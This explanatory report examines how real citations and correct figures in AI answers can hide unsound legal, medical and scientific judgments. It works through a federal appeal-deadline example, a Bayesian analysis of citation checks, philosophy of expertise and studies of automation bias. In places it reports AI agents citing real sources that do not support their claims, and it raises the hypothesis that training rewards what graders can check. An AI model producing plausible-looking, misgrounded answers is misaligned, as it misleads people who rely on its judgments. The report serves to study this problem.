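# When accurate details hide errors of judgment in AI output

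## What in an AI answer can be checked, and what has to be judged?

AI chatbots and research tools answer questions about law, medicine and science in prose that includes citations, dates, figures and quotations. A reader with no training can quickly search to check whether a statute has the number given or whether a journal article exists. Other questions require interpretation, such as what a court decision means, whether it covers this case, what the answer left out, and what the person asking should do next. Researchers in several fields, from the philosophy of expertise to machine learning, have asked how far accurate details are evidence of sound judgment, whether readers treat them as evidence, and what follows when readers are wrong to do so.

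### A real rule and a wrong deadline

Suppose someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The court enters judgment on May 1, 2026, and the person asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for the 30-day limit. That rule exists, its number is right, and it covers the time for civil appeals. But the answer is wrong, because the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives every party 60 days when one of them is a United States agency. This person has until June 30.

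Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) devised the example in *Position*, which argues that evaluators should ask whether legal authority supports each claim an AI system makes. They wrote the answer by hand, so it illustrates this kind of error but isn't evidence of how often any model makes it.

Someone who believed the answer on day 40 would abandon an appeal that was still open. Someone who had lost to a private company and believed a 60-day answer would file too late. The periods are jurisdictional, as the Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* notes, so a court cannot excuse the mistake beyond the short extensions the rule allows.

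The chatbot's answer is sound only if seven things are true. The times are rough estimates for one citation in a short answer.

| What has to hold | In the appeal answer | Who can check it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes | Anyone, or software | Seconds to minutes |
| The quotation is exact | Yes, if the answer quotes only the 30-day words | Anyone who can open the text | Minutes |
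| The source supports the claim | In part: 30 days is the default | A careful reader for a short rule, a lawyer for a long opinion | Minutes to half an hour |
| The source applies to these facts | No: a federal agency was a party | Someone who knows which facts matter | Minutes for a specialist; a layperson may not know to ask |
| The source has the weight given to it | Yes: the rule binds the federal appeals courts | Someone who knows how authorities rank | Minutes for a lawyer with a good database |
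| Nothing decisive is missing | No: the 60-day rule is missing | Someone who knows the field | No natural end |
| The conclusion follows | No | Someone who has settled the other six | Depends on the other six |

The quotation row concerns the words "within 30 days after entry of the judgment or order appealed from", which appear in the official text, as reproduced in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026). Earlier in the same sentence, the rule makes an exception for cases governed by three other provisions, including Rule 4(a)(1)(B). A quotation that omits this exception is still exact, so a reader who only compared it with the rule word by word would find no error.

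Rule 4(a)(4), which the exception also cites, shows why a search for omissions has no natural end. If either side files one of several post-judgment motions in time, such as a motion for a new trial, the time to appeal starts for all parties only when the court disposes of the last such motion. So "60 days from judgment" can be wrong too. Here the source at least refers to its own exceptions. Often the answer depends on a later case or a separate statute that the cited text doesn't mention.

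If the opponent were a private company, the same 30-day answer, word for word, would be correct. Checking the citation cannot show whether the answer is right, because that depends on who the other party is.

The rows of the table overlap, of course. The rule that does not apply, the missing exception and the bad conclusion are really one mistake, and other researchers divide the ground more coarsely. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, scored citations in AI-written reports on Chinese law for existence (E), fidelity (F, whether the report describes the source faithfully, conditions and exceptions included) and applicability (A, whether the source supports the particular claim). Their trust score for a report with N citations is the average of the products:

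trust = (1/N) × Σ EᵢFᵢAᵢ

The trust score is the product of three measures, so a citation with zero applicability gets a trust score of zero even if the source is real. Small losses on each measure also compound. Deli_DR, an agentic research system, averaged between 0.91 and 0.95 on each measure but only 0.81 on trust.

### What each check costs

An existence check confirms that a cited source is real and correctly identified. Software already does much of this. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* finds every case citation in a block of text and looks each one up in a database of about 18 million. People without legal training can also check citations by hand, and the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* advise the public to search a case-law database for any citation they doubt.

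A support check means reading the source to see whether it backs the claim that cites it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds. A database lookup exposes two of them, the invented case and the case name that belongs to a different citation. Finding the other three (a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the point) requires reading the opinion. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives an example from a filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a quotation that the opinion does not contain.

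A reader who wants to check a citation may not be able to open the source. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, tried to fetch the full text of 992 references from scientific papers and got 571, or 57.6%. They found no free copy of 231 of the others. The retrieval rate was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, although a layperson has more reason to check a medical claim. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people who represent themselves in American courts usually lack the commercial databases that lawyers use, and that many do not know a chatbot can invent a case.

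Once the text is open, a checker spends the time reading and thinking, and people who know the work have guessed how long this takes. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first-pass annotator needs 10 to 20 minutes to list the claims in answers to one narrow legal question and link them to sources, and that legal review of a difficult item adds 20 to 40 minutes. A columnist at Above the Law, a legal news site, supposed that checking 25 case citations for existence and support could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each.

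*FactReview* (2026) measured how long people take to judge a whole argument and how many problems they find. Master's and PhD students with reviewing experience spent an average of 95.6 minutes reviewing each research paper without AI help and identified 5.6 of the issues on a reference list. Participants who had an AI-written report to work from identified 9.4, so those working without one missed many of the issues.

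Medical editors have begun to divide the work this way. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) propose that a journal's office check, mostly with software, that references exist and that their details are correct. Editors, peer reviewers and subject experts would then decide whether each article supports the claim it is cited for. The paper rates the scope for automating that decision as low to moderate.

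Checking whether a citation leads to a real paper and checking whether that paper supports the claim can give very different results. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI agents produced while working on open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. With one language model as judge, 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim; with a judge from a different model family, the share was 10.6%. Jeong had not yet compared either judge with human experts, so the size of the gap between the two checks is uncertain, though it is large on both estimates. One agent reported vaccine efficacy of about 91% and cited the identifier of a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, so a citation that doesn't support a claim removes the reason offered for believing it but does not prove the claim false.

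### A line that moves with the reader

The parts of an AI answer range from checkable to judgment-laden. A part is checkable if a reader without expertise can quickly confirm or refute it against a source, as with a citation, a date or a quotation. A part is judgment-laden if its soundness depends on interpretation, weighing, selection or inference, so that assessing it takes expertise or long work. A claim is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply, as the 30-day answer does.

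Apart from the clearest cases, the difference between checking and judging is one of degree. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided citation errors into those a checker can spot without understanding the source, such as changing "30% of participants" to "50%", and those that require understanding, such as stretching a finding about Twitter to all social media. Two of the researchers labelled the same errors independently and agreed reasonably well, though some cases were borderline. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what luck would produce) was 0.76 on one set of 15 errors and 0.63 on another of 49.

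What can be checked depends on the reader as much as on the text. An appellate lawyer who sees "Department of Veterans Affairs" in the question thinks of the 60-day rule before reaching the citation. A layperson could find the same rule by reading one paragraph further, but has no particular reason to read on once the number matches. If the source were a forty-page opinion instead of a short rule, the lawyer could still routinely check whether it supports the answer, but the layperson might not be able to.

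The parts of an answer that require judgment can still be right or wrong. The deadline in the example is 60 days whether or not the person asking can find that out, and the U.S. Congress restated in the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* that it is 60 days for all parties. Specialists who do the reading also tend to agree. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, two law-trained annotators labelled 148 assertions as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, and chose the same label for 88.5% of them. Verma also found that specialists mostly agreed, though in a tiny sample of 20 citations. Three legal analysts judged whether each citation was on point, and all three agreed on nine of the ten from court opinions and eight of the ten from briefs.

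Even this deadline can be hard for judges to apply. Justia's *United States v. Conner* (2018) summarises a case in which a federal appeals court dismissed an appeal as late and then withdrew the dismissal. The government had been a party to one of several lawsuits that the trial court had joined together, but the appeal concerned a different one. On reconsideration, the court held that the 60-day deadline still applied. The judges corrected their mistake by going back to their own earlier decisions, so the question was not a matter of taste. Some legal questions are open because valid authorities conflict. A sound answer to such a question reports the conflict, and an answer that presents one side as settled law makes an error that a reader can demonstrate with enough work.

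### Trust, and three claims about it

Readers can't check everything, so they have to decide how much to take on trust. Their trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable each part of an answer is. For the chatbot in the example, that might mean accepting the rule number at a glance and treating the deadline as unconfirmed. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI fact-checkers in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*. These tools may be good at picking out claims to check but worse at the arithmetic needed to check them, so users need a different level of trust for each task.

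Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output that one could have rejected. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more loosely, as trusting AI outputs "without sufficient scrutiny". A person who reads "30 days" in an AI answer and confirms that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, but never opens the rule, has still shown automation bias despite doing some checking.

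This report also uses two terms from engineering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches a collection of documents and writes its answer from what it finds. This makes invented sources less likely, but a model can retrieve all of Rule 4 and still apply the wrong paragraph. A reward model is trained to predict which answers human raters prefer, and developers then use its scores to train a language model. Errors that the raters miss may not lower an answer's score.

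People who worry about accurate details and bad judgment often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that AI answers with real citations and correct figures contain unsound interpretations, omissions and conclusions. Counting such errors settles that, though the count needs a human baseline. Well before chatbots, reviews had put the share of misquoted assertions in medical papers at 20 to 25%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) recalculated that share and found a lower figure.

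Another claim is that accurate details cause people to miss the errors, supposedly through trust transfer, which means trusting one part of an answer more because another part proved accurate. Jeong hypothesizes that this may make a citation to a real paper more hazardous than an obvious fabrication. To test the claim, an experiment would show people the same unsound answer with and without the accurate details. They might miss the error equally often either way.

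The remaining claim is that training makes such errors more common, because raters and automatic graders reward what they can check. Testing this requires comparing models before and after training, or under different training signals. Even a long list of misgrounded citations in court filings shows only that the errors occur.

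## When is accuracy on one part evidence about another?

A reader who confirms that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists has learned something about the chatbot's answer. How much this bears on the deadline depends on how often chatbot answers with the right rule number also have the right deadline, regardless of what readers believe. Philosophers worked on a version of this problem before chatbots existed, because people often have to take advice from experts whose reasoning they cannot follow.

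### Goldman's novice

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asked how a novice could be justified in believing one of two experts who disagree. Some of an expert's statements are esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Others are exoteric, so the novice may be able to check them. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, so the novice has to rely on indirect evidence. Goldman listed five kinds: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials and ratings they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

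Goldman thought the last of these might be the best, but novices who can't judge answers in a field seem unable to know how often someone has answered correctly. Goldman replied that whether people can check a statement depends on their position, which can change. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have a way of knowing that novices lack, so a novice can reasonably trust that person about the next eclipse. The same reasoning applies to a doctor who picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands.

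An expert's past answers give a novice reason to trust a new one only if the novice could not have given those answers at the time but can eventually confirm them. The expert must also have been right repeatedly, preferably on questions with too many possible answers for guessing to work, and the new question must be in the same domain as the old ones.

A correct citation meets only some of these conditions. With millions of cases to choose from, it is not a lucky guess. But it was not esoteric either, because anyone could have found the rule by searching when the chatbot did. Search is enough to explain a correct rule number, even if the chatbot has no understanding of appeals, whereas a run of correct eclipse predictions is hard to explain without astronomy.

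Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives an example in which even a good record in the right domain isn't enough. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. A customer might check whether other mechanics recommend new pads as often, but any difference could come from how and where their customers drive. Finding out would take something like a randomised study.

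Levy's broader objection is that Goldman's criteria can't give novices the independent basis for judging experts that Goldman wanted. To tell whether experts agreed independently, or whether a claimed success was real, a novice needs much of the expertise that novices lack. Levy says people do use the criteria, but to extend trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to its papers. Someone who starts by trusting bad sources can apply the same criteria just as carefully and end up trusting more bad sources.

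Others have been more hopeful. Elizabeth Anderson, whose work Levy discusses, held that ordinary citizens can rank experts by credentials with a simple web search. Johnny Brennan defended guarded optimism about novices, then conceded in an exchange on the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective that two critics were right to temper it further. The philosopher Guerrero added the problem of incentives, since an expert who knows more than a novice may also want something different.

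Goldman later argued that algorithms such as Google's search engine are experts, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018). His 2001 paper separates a field's primary questions, which researchers want answered, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. A chatbot that searches well might be that kind of expert on appeals, able to find the rule but unreliable on the deadline.

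### What a pass is worth

Levy's mechanic shows that a record on one task needs some link to another before it counts as evidence there. Bayes' rule measures the link. Let *p* be the chance, before any checking, that the judgment in an answer is sound. Let *a* be the share of sound answers whose citations all check out, and *b* the share of unsound answers whose citations all check out. Then

P(sound | pass) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

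P(sound | fail) = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

The ratio that matters is *a* to *b* after a pass and 1 − *a* to 1 − *b* after a failure.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose that 70% of answers are sound, and that the citations all check out in 95% of the sound answers and 30% of the unsound ones. If an answer's citations all check out, the chance that it is sound rises from 70% to 88%. Then the developer adds a citation tool that leaves the judgments unchanged, and the citations now all check out in 99% of sound answers and 95% of unsound ones. The same check now raises the chance only to 71%.

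| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers that pass | 95% | 99% |
| Unsound answers that pass | 30% | 95% |
| Passes per 1,000 answers | 755 | 978 |
| Chance that a passing answer is sound | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Failures per 1,000 answers | 245 | 22 |
| Chance that a failing answer is sound | 0.14 | 0.32 |

With the tool, a pass raises the chance that an answer is sound only from 0.70 to 0.71, which is hardly worth the effort of checking. Even if the tool passed every sound answer, the chance would still round to 0.71 as long as 95% of unsound answers also passed. But a failure lowers the chance to 0.32, because an unsound answer is five times as likely to fail as a sound one (5% against 1%).

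A reader can't rely on failures alone, though, because they are so rare. Of the 300 unsound answers in every thousand, 285 now pass. And a failure is evidence that an answer is unsound only while the tool's remaining mistakes are more common in unsound answers than in sound ones.

Goldman applied the same ratio to agreement between experts. If a second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether a claim is true or false, the agreement adds no evidence for the claim. Goldman calls the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first. A 40% chance of agreeing is as uninformative as a 100% chance, provided it's the same whether the claim is true or false. Similarly, if a tool finds a real authority for right and wrong conclusions alike, the authority is little evidence that a conclusion is right.

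In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle about non-independent opinions that Goldman drew from this, and says the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. But it is a theorem that equal likelihoods cancel, so the disagreement must be about which real opinions have equal likelihoods.

### Why the details used to say more

When a person wrote a legal memo by hand, a correct page number and an exact quotation usually meant that the writer had opened the case. The work of getting those details right also gave the writer a chance to understand the case. Someone who skipped that work would tend to get the details wrong too.

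Even in human writing, a correct reference is imperfect evidence that the author read the source. *Read before you cite!* used misprints to estimate that only about 20% of citers had read the original. If many papers repeat the same misprint in a reference, most of their authors probably copied it from another reference list. The method works only for famous papers, which attract enough misprints to count, and an author might read a paper and still copy the reference for convenience. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up covering twelve high-profile papers, reports a lively debate about whether copying a reference implies not reading the paper, and describes its own estimate as the share of citations that authors copied. A repeated misprint is stronger evidence of copying than a correct reference is of reading, because copying a correct reference leaves no trace.

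Human authors also misread their sources. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and references, and found that 16.9% of quotations misstated the source in some way and 8.0% seriously. The rate had not improved since the 1980s. It is about the same as the share of unsupported citations that Jeong's AI judges found in the work of biomedical agents, though the definitions differ. Baethge and Jergas left out technical errors such as misspelled names, so their figures can't show whether the same authors made both kinds of mistake. The claim that accurate details and understanding went together in human work rests mostly on how people did the work.

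There is better evidence that a sign of quality can become unreliable once machines produce it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models (2026)* examined how complex writing relates to a manuscript's merit, using peer-review outcomes. More complex writing went with more merit in papers written without a language model, but with less merit in papers written with one. Like accurate detail, complex prose was once hard to produce without ability, though it is not a checkable detail in the sense used here.

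### Retrieval, repair and selection

Retrieval gives a model real sources whether or not it understands them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write reports with citations on research questions. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. Another language model judged topic and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its support judgments to calibrate it.

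Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score for support, with 76.8% of its claims supported, and 98.7% of its links worked. Even if every supported claim had a working link, only 77.8% of the claims with working links would be supported (76.8 divided by 98.7). Finding that a link worked should therefore have raised a reader's confidence in the claim's support by at most one percentage point. Confirming that the page was on topic could raise the figure to 80.3% at most. For GPT-5.4, 100.0% of links worked but 47.7% of claims had support, so a working link was no evidence that a claim was supported.

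The researchers also varied how much searching a model could do. As GPT-5.4 went from 2 tool calls to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, while working links and topical relevance both stayed above 95%. Support fell less for Claude Opus 4.6, from 80.0% to 57.9%. A reader who clicked the links and glanced at the pages would have seen almost no difference between the well-supported reports and the poorly supported ones. Newer models may score higher on support, but that alone wouldn't make a working link more informative. Support is also only one step towards a sound conclusion, so the study shows only that passing an easy check is weak evidence of passing a somewhat harder one.

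Correcting citations also weakens the link between their accuracy and the quality of the rest of the work. An author who fixes what a citation checker flags can remove invented works and still leave real ones that do not support the claim. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations (2026)* lists this as the last of three levels of faulty citation. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations (2026)* reports that final checks at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers. If the authors replaced these with real references, readers could no longer tell those papers from the others published there. Lawyers have similarly corrected the citations in court briefs while keeping the argument.

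Repairing failed answers can also make a pass weaker evidence of soundness without changing the evidence from a failure. Suppose that, in the invented example without the tool, somebody repairs nine out of ten failing answers, whether sound or unsound. The pass rates rise to 99.5% for sound answers and 93% for unsound ones, so a pass raises the chance that an answer is sound only from 0.70 to 0.71. But repair cuts both failure rates by the same factor, so the ratio between them is unchanged, and an answer that still fails has a 0.14 chance of being sound, as before. In the table, a failure became weaker evidence because the tool removed a larger share of the failures from unsound answers (about 93%) than from sound ones (80%).

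Suppose software discards every draft with a bad citation and has the model generate another before the reader sees anything. Every delivered answer then passes the citation check, so a reader who repeats it learns nothing. Whether this selection improves the answers depends on why the judgments go wrong. If each draft is a fresh attempt at the judgment, selection raises the share of sound answers from 70% to 88%. If a bad judgment comes from misreading the question, every draft repeats it, and the software delivers the first one with clean citations, after about three tries on average. The share of sound answers then stays at 70%.

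Even in the better case, readers can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader knows from experience that 88% of the delivered answers are sound. If they treat a clean set of citations as further evidence, they would raise their estimate to 96%. The right figure is still 88%, because the reader's check only repeats the software's.

Screening output with a check also leaves behind the errors that the check can't detect. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, went through the 9,012 references in 50 survey papers about language models and found that 13 were fabricated. Nine of these combined parts of real works with invented authors or altered titles. Two of those nine carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so screening by identifier would miss them, though İlter doesn't show that anyone had screened the references beforehand.

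### What a failure still shows

In May 2026, arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain proof that they didn't check a language model's output, such as an invented reference. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, explained that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper", as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. Dietterich infers the authors' working habits from one error. If nobody checked the invented reference, perhaps nobody checked the rest of the paper. A real reference doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because it can be correct even if nobody checked it.

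Some evidence supports a milder version of this. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references and estimated how many do not exist by comparing the rate of untraceable references with the rate before language models. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the estimate reached 2.2% of references by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Rejection is a rough stand-in for unsoundness, and moderators may have rejected some manuscripts because they noticed the fake references, so part of the gap may not reflect other flaws in the work.

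The same audit is a reason not to go as far as Dietterich, because it found invented references spread over many papers, most of which had only a few. İlter found the opposite pattern in a far smaller sample, where two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications and many other faulty references. That pattern suggests carelessness affects a whole reference list, but it isn't direct evidence about the reasoning in those papers.

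A lookup can also fail when the citation is sound. The first version of İlter's own study reported that 17% of the citations, 939 in all, could not be found. On re-examination, none of the 939 corresponded to a fabricated reference, and at least 652 led to the cited work. Much of the problem came from software that misread the references in PDF files. A reader whose tool can't find a source should look for it by hand before concluding anything about the author.

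### When some transfer is reasonable

There is also a good case for trust transfer, which so far has looked like a mistake, or at least a habit that retrieval has made obsolete. A careful writer or a better model may be better at both details and judgment. If readers don't know how good their source is, accurate details help them find out.

Suppose half of all answers come from a strong system and half from a weak one. The strong system gets every citation right in 95% of its answers and the judgment right in 90%, compared with 40% and 50% for the weak system. Suppose also that, within each system, good citations and good judgment are unrelated. A reader who can't tell which system wrote an answer starts with a 70% chance that its judgment is right. If every citation checks out, the answer is more likely to have come from the strong system, so the reader is right to trust its judgment more,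 and the chance rises to 78%. If any citation is wrong, the chance falls to 53%.

But the gain comes entirely from learning which system wrote the answer. A reader who already knows that the strong system wrote it should stay at 0.90 whatever the citations show. And if both systems get a tool that makes their citations correct 99% of the time, correct citations no longer help the reader tell the systems apart.

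In Onweller and colleagues' scores for 14 models, topical relevance and support rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67, or about 0.58 among the 11 strongest models. On-topic sources are therefore some reason to think better of an unfamiliar research tool. There are large exceptions, though, such as GPT-5.4, which came second for relevance but scored below average for support. Baethge and Jergas found a weak relationship of a similar kind among human authors, with somewhat fewer misquotations in more frequently cited journals.

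How much accurate details should raise a reader's trust in a tool's conclusions therefore depends on what the reader already knows about the tool. A first-time user can learn from its citations, but someone who has used it for a year and knows how often its conclusions are right learns little from another correct rule number.

### The halo effect and Gell-Mann amnesia

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a good impression of one trait colours judgments of other traits, whether or not the traits go together. To an observer, it can look just like reasonable transfer, since in both cases the reader sees good citations and thinks better of the conclusion. The two would differ when the link between good citations and sound conclusions changes. In the invented example, if a reader learns that software now supplies the citations, the reasonable gain in confidence from a pass shrinks from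 18 percentage points to one, but a reader under a halo effect would go on gaining about as much as before.

People show Gell-Mann amnesia when they notice errors in one part of a source but still trust the rest. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described the effect in a talk and named it after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. In his example, a reader finds that a newspaper story on a subject they know well is badly wrong, then turns the page and reads about foreign affairs as if the rest of the paper were more reliable. A lawyer would make the same mistake by catching a chatbot misstating the law and then taking its medical advice without question. Both have seen the source fail a check, which is more informative than seeing it pass, but they ignore that result when judging the rest.

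Crichton offered only an anecdote, so experiments on how people generalise from a machine's errors are a better guide to how common this is. He contrasted newspaper readers with courts, citing the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, by which a witness who is untruthful in one part is untruthful in all. The maxim is too strong as a rule of inference. Even in the example where a failure is the strongest evidence against the rest of an answer, one in seven failing answers is sound. A newspaper's science story and its foreign news usually come from different reporters, so an error in one is evidence about the other only to the extent that they share editors and standards.

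## Do people trust a system as a whole or part by part?

Crichton's newspaper reader notices errors on one page and trusts the next page anyway. In experiments with automated equipment, people have more often done the opposite, losing some trust in devices that work because another device failed. Psychologists call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each device by its own record. Most of these experiments study how distrust spreads. For AI answers, it matters more whether trust spreads from a part that proved accurate to one that nobody has checked, and less of the research addresses that.

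### Following bad advice and missing what it leaves out

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that this bias can cause. Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to.

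Both kinds of error could happen in the appeal example. A lawyer makes an error of commission by telling the client on day 40 that it is too late to appeal, despite being able to see that the opponent is a federal agency. A lawyer who never asks whether anyone filed a post-judgment motion, because the chatbot didn't mention one, makes an error of omission, even if that lawyer confirmed every citation in the answer.

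Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) uses a 1993 definition in which complacent people are slow or inaccurate in detecting that an automated system has failed. Complacency is therefore a failure of monitoring, whereas automation bias appears in people's decisions. They often occur together, since someone who has stopped watching for errors is likely to act on them.

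People show automation bias with language models too. *The unintended negative consequences* describes a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias, relying on it in their diagnoses even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, confident prose might make the bias more likely, but that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

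Automation bias alone doesn't show trust transfer. Someone who accepts whatever a chatbot says, without noticing whether any of it is accurate, has the bias, but their trust in one part of the answer doesn't depend on the accuracy of another. To detect transfer, an experimenter has to change how reliable one part is and see whether people treat another part differently.

### When one gauge has a bad aid

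For their conference paper *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability instead of keeping a separate estimate for each.

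Keller and Rice also addressed the question in a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, by Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), summarises it and the experiments that followed. Participants in the 2009 study could accept or ignore advice from aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. But the sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, one bad aid made up half the system.

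Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, so that three perfect aids could accompany one imperfect aid. They dropped the tracking task, in case people had lumped the aids together only because they were too busy to tell them apart. They also varied how much information and feedback participants received. People still mostly treated the aids as a unit. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports a four-gauge experiment with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but people's rates of agreement with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust.

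Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports related work in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid either gave false alarms, reporting failures that had not happened, or missed failures that had. Both kinds of error made people trust the seven perfect aids less, but false alarms reduced trust more. The same pattern appeared in how people responded to warnings and in how they behaved when an aid gave none.

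In an AI answer, an invented case is a bit like a false alarm, because it is on the page for a reader to find, while a missing exception is more like a miss. Ross found that people were less likely to agree with an aid's next correct recommendation after an obvious error than after a subtle one. If readers of AI answers behave the same way, a citation tool that removes invented cases removes the errors that would have made readers most wary.

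### Imagined failures on planes and in cars

Rice and colleagues also tested system-wide trust with surveys. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the mask system, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor, from −3 to +3. Those who had imagined the failure gave lower ratings, including for the devices that had not failed. They found the same pattern when they asked 120 other people to imagine driving a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light.

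The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings in the flight survey and 33% in the car survey, after setting aside variation due to other factors (partial eta squared of 0.37 and 0.33). These effects look large, but they overstate how much distrust spread to the other devices because they cover all five, including the one that failed. Trust also fell more for some devices than for others, which suggests that people didn't treat the plane or the car entirely as one thing.

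Rice and colleagues tested about a dozen traits, including age, education and familiarity with automation, to see which predicted who loses trust in this way. The only one that did was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. It explained 21% of the variation in how much trust people lost in the plane's working devices, and 18% for the car's. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India and asked about trust in people as well as machines. Trust in the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and even the airline's chief executive fell. Emotion partly explained the link between the failure and the trust ratings.

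It's not obvious that these passengers were making a mistake. The same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a fault in one is some evidence of poor maintenance, and the passengers knew nothing else about the landing gear. Judging one part by another is reasonable when they share a cause like this. Lumping the aids together is harder to defend in the gauge experiments, where people could see how each one performed. Even there, someone who has watched an aid for only a few minutes might sensibly give some weight to how similar aids are doing.

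### Trust that stayed with one part

Earlier research had found that people can trust each part of a system separately, which is called component-specific trust. In experiments in the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which one of three subsystems sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. People's trust in the faulty subsystem could change without changing their trust in the others, according to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022).

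Lopez and colleagues tested whether giving each part of a system its own voice leads people to judge the parts separately. They had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by delegating to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room system was right only 60% of the time, while the other rooms still worked perfectly. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

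| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell in the living-room system and didn't change significantly elsewhere. With one voice, trust in the three good rooms rose by about 20 points. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because a failure in one room changed trust in the others. But distrust didn't spread in either group. The good rooms may have looked better next to the living room, or the students may have been learning how reliable those rooms were, since they had rated perfect systems at about 46 out of 100. Lopez and colleagues consider the second explanation and reply that trust in the good rooms changed while their reliability stayed the same.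 That doesn't rule it out, because by then the students had seen four times as many further trials. But learning doesn't explain why only the one-voice group raised its ratings.

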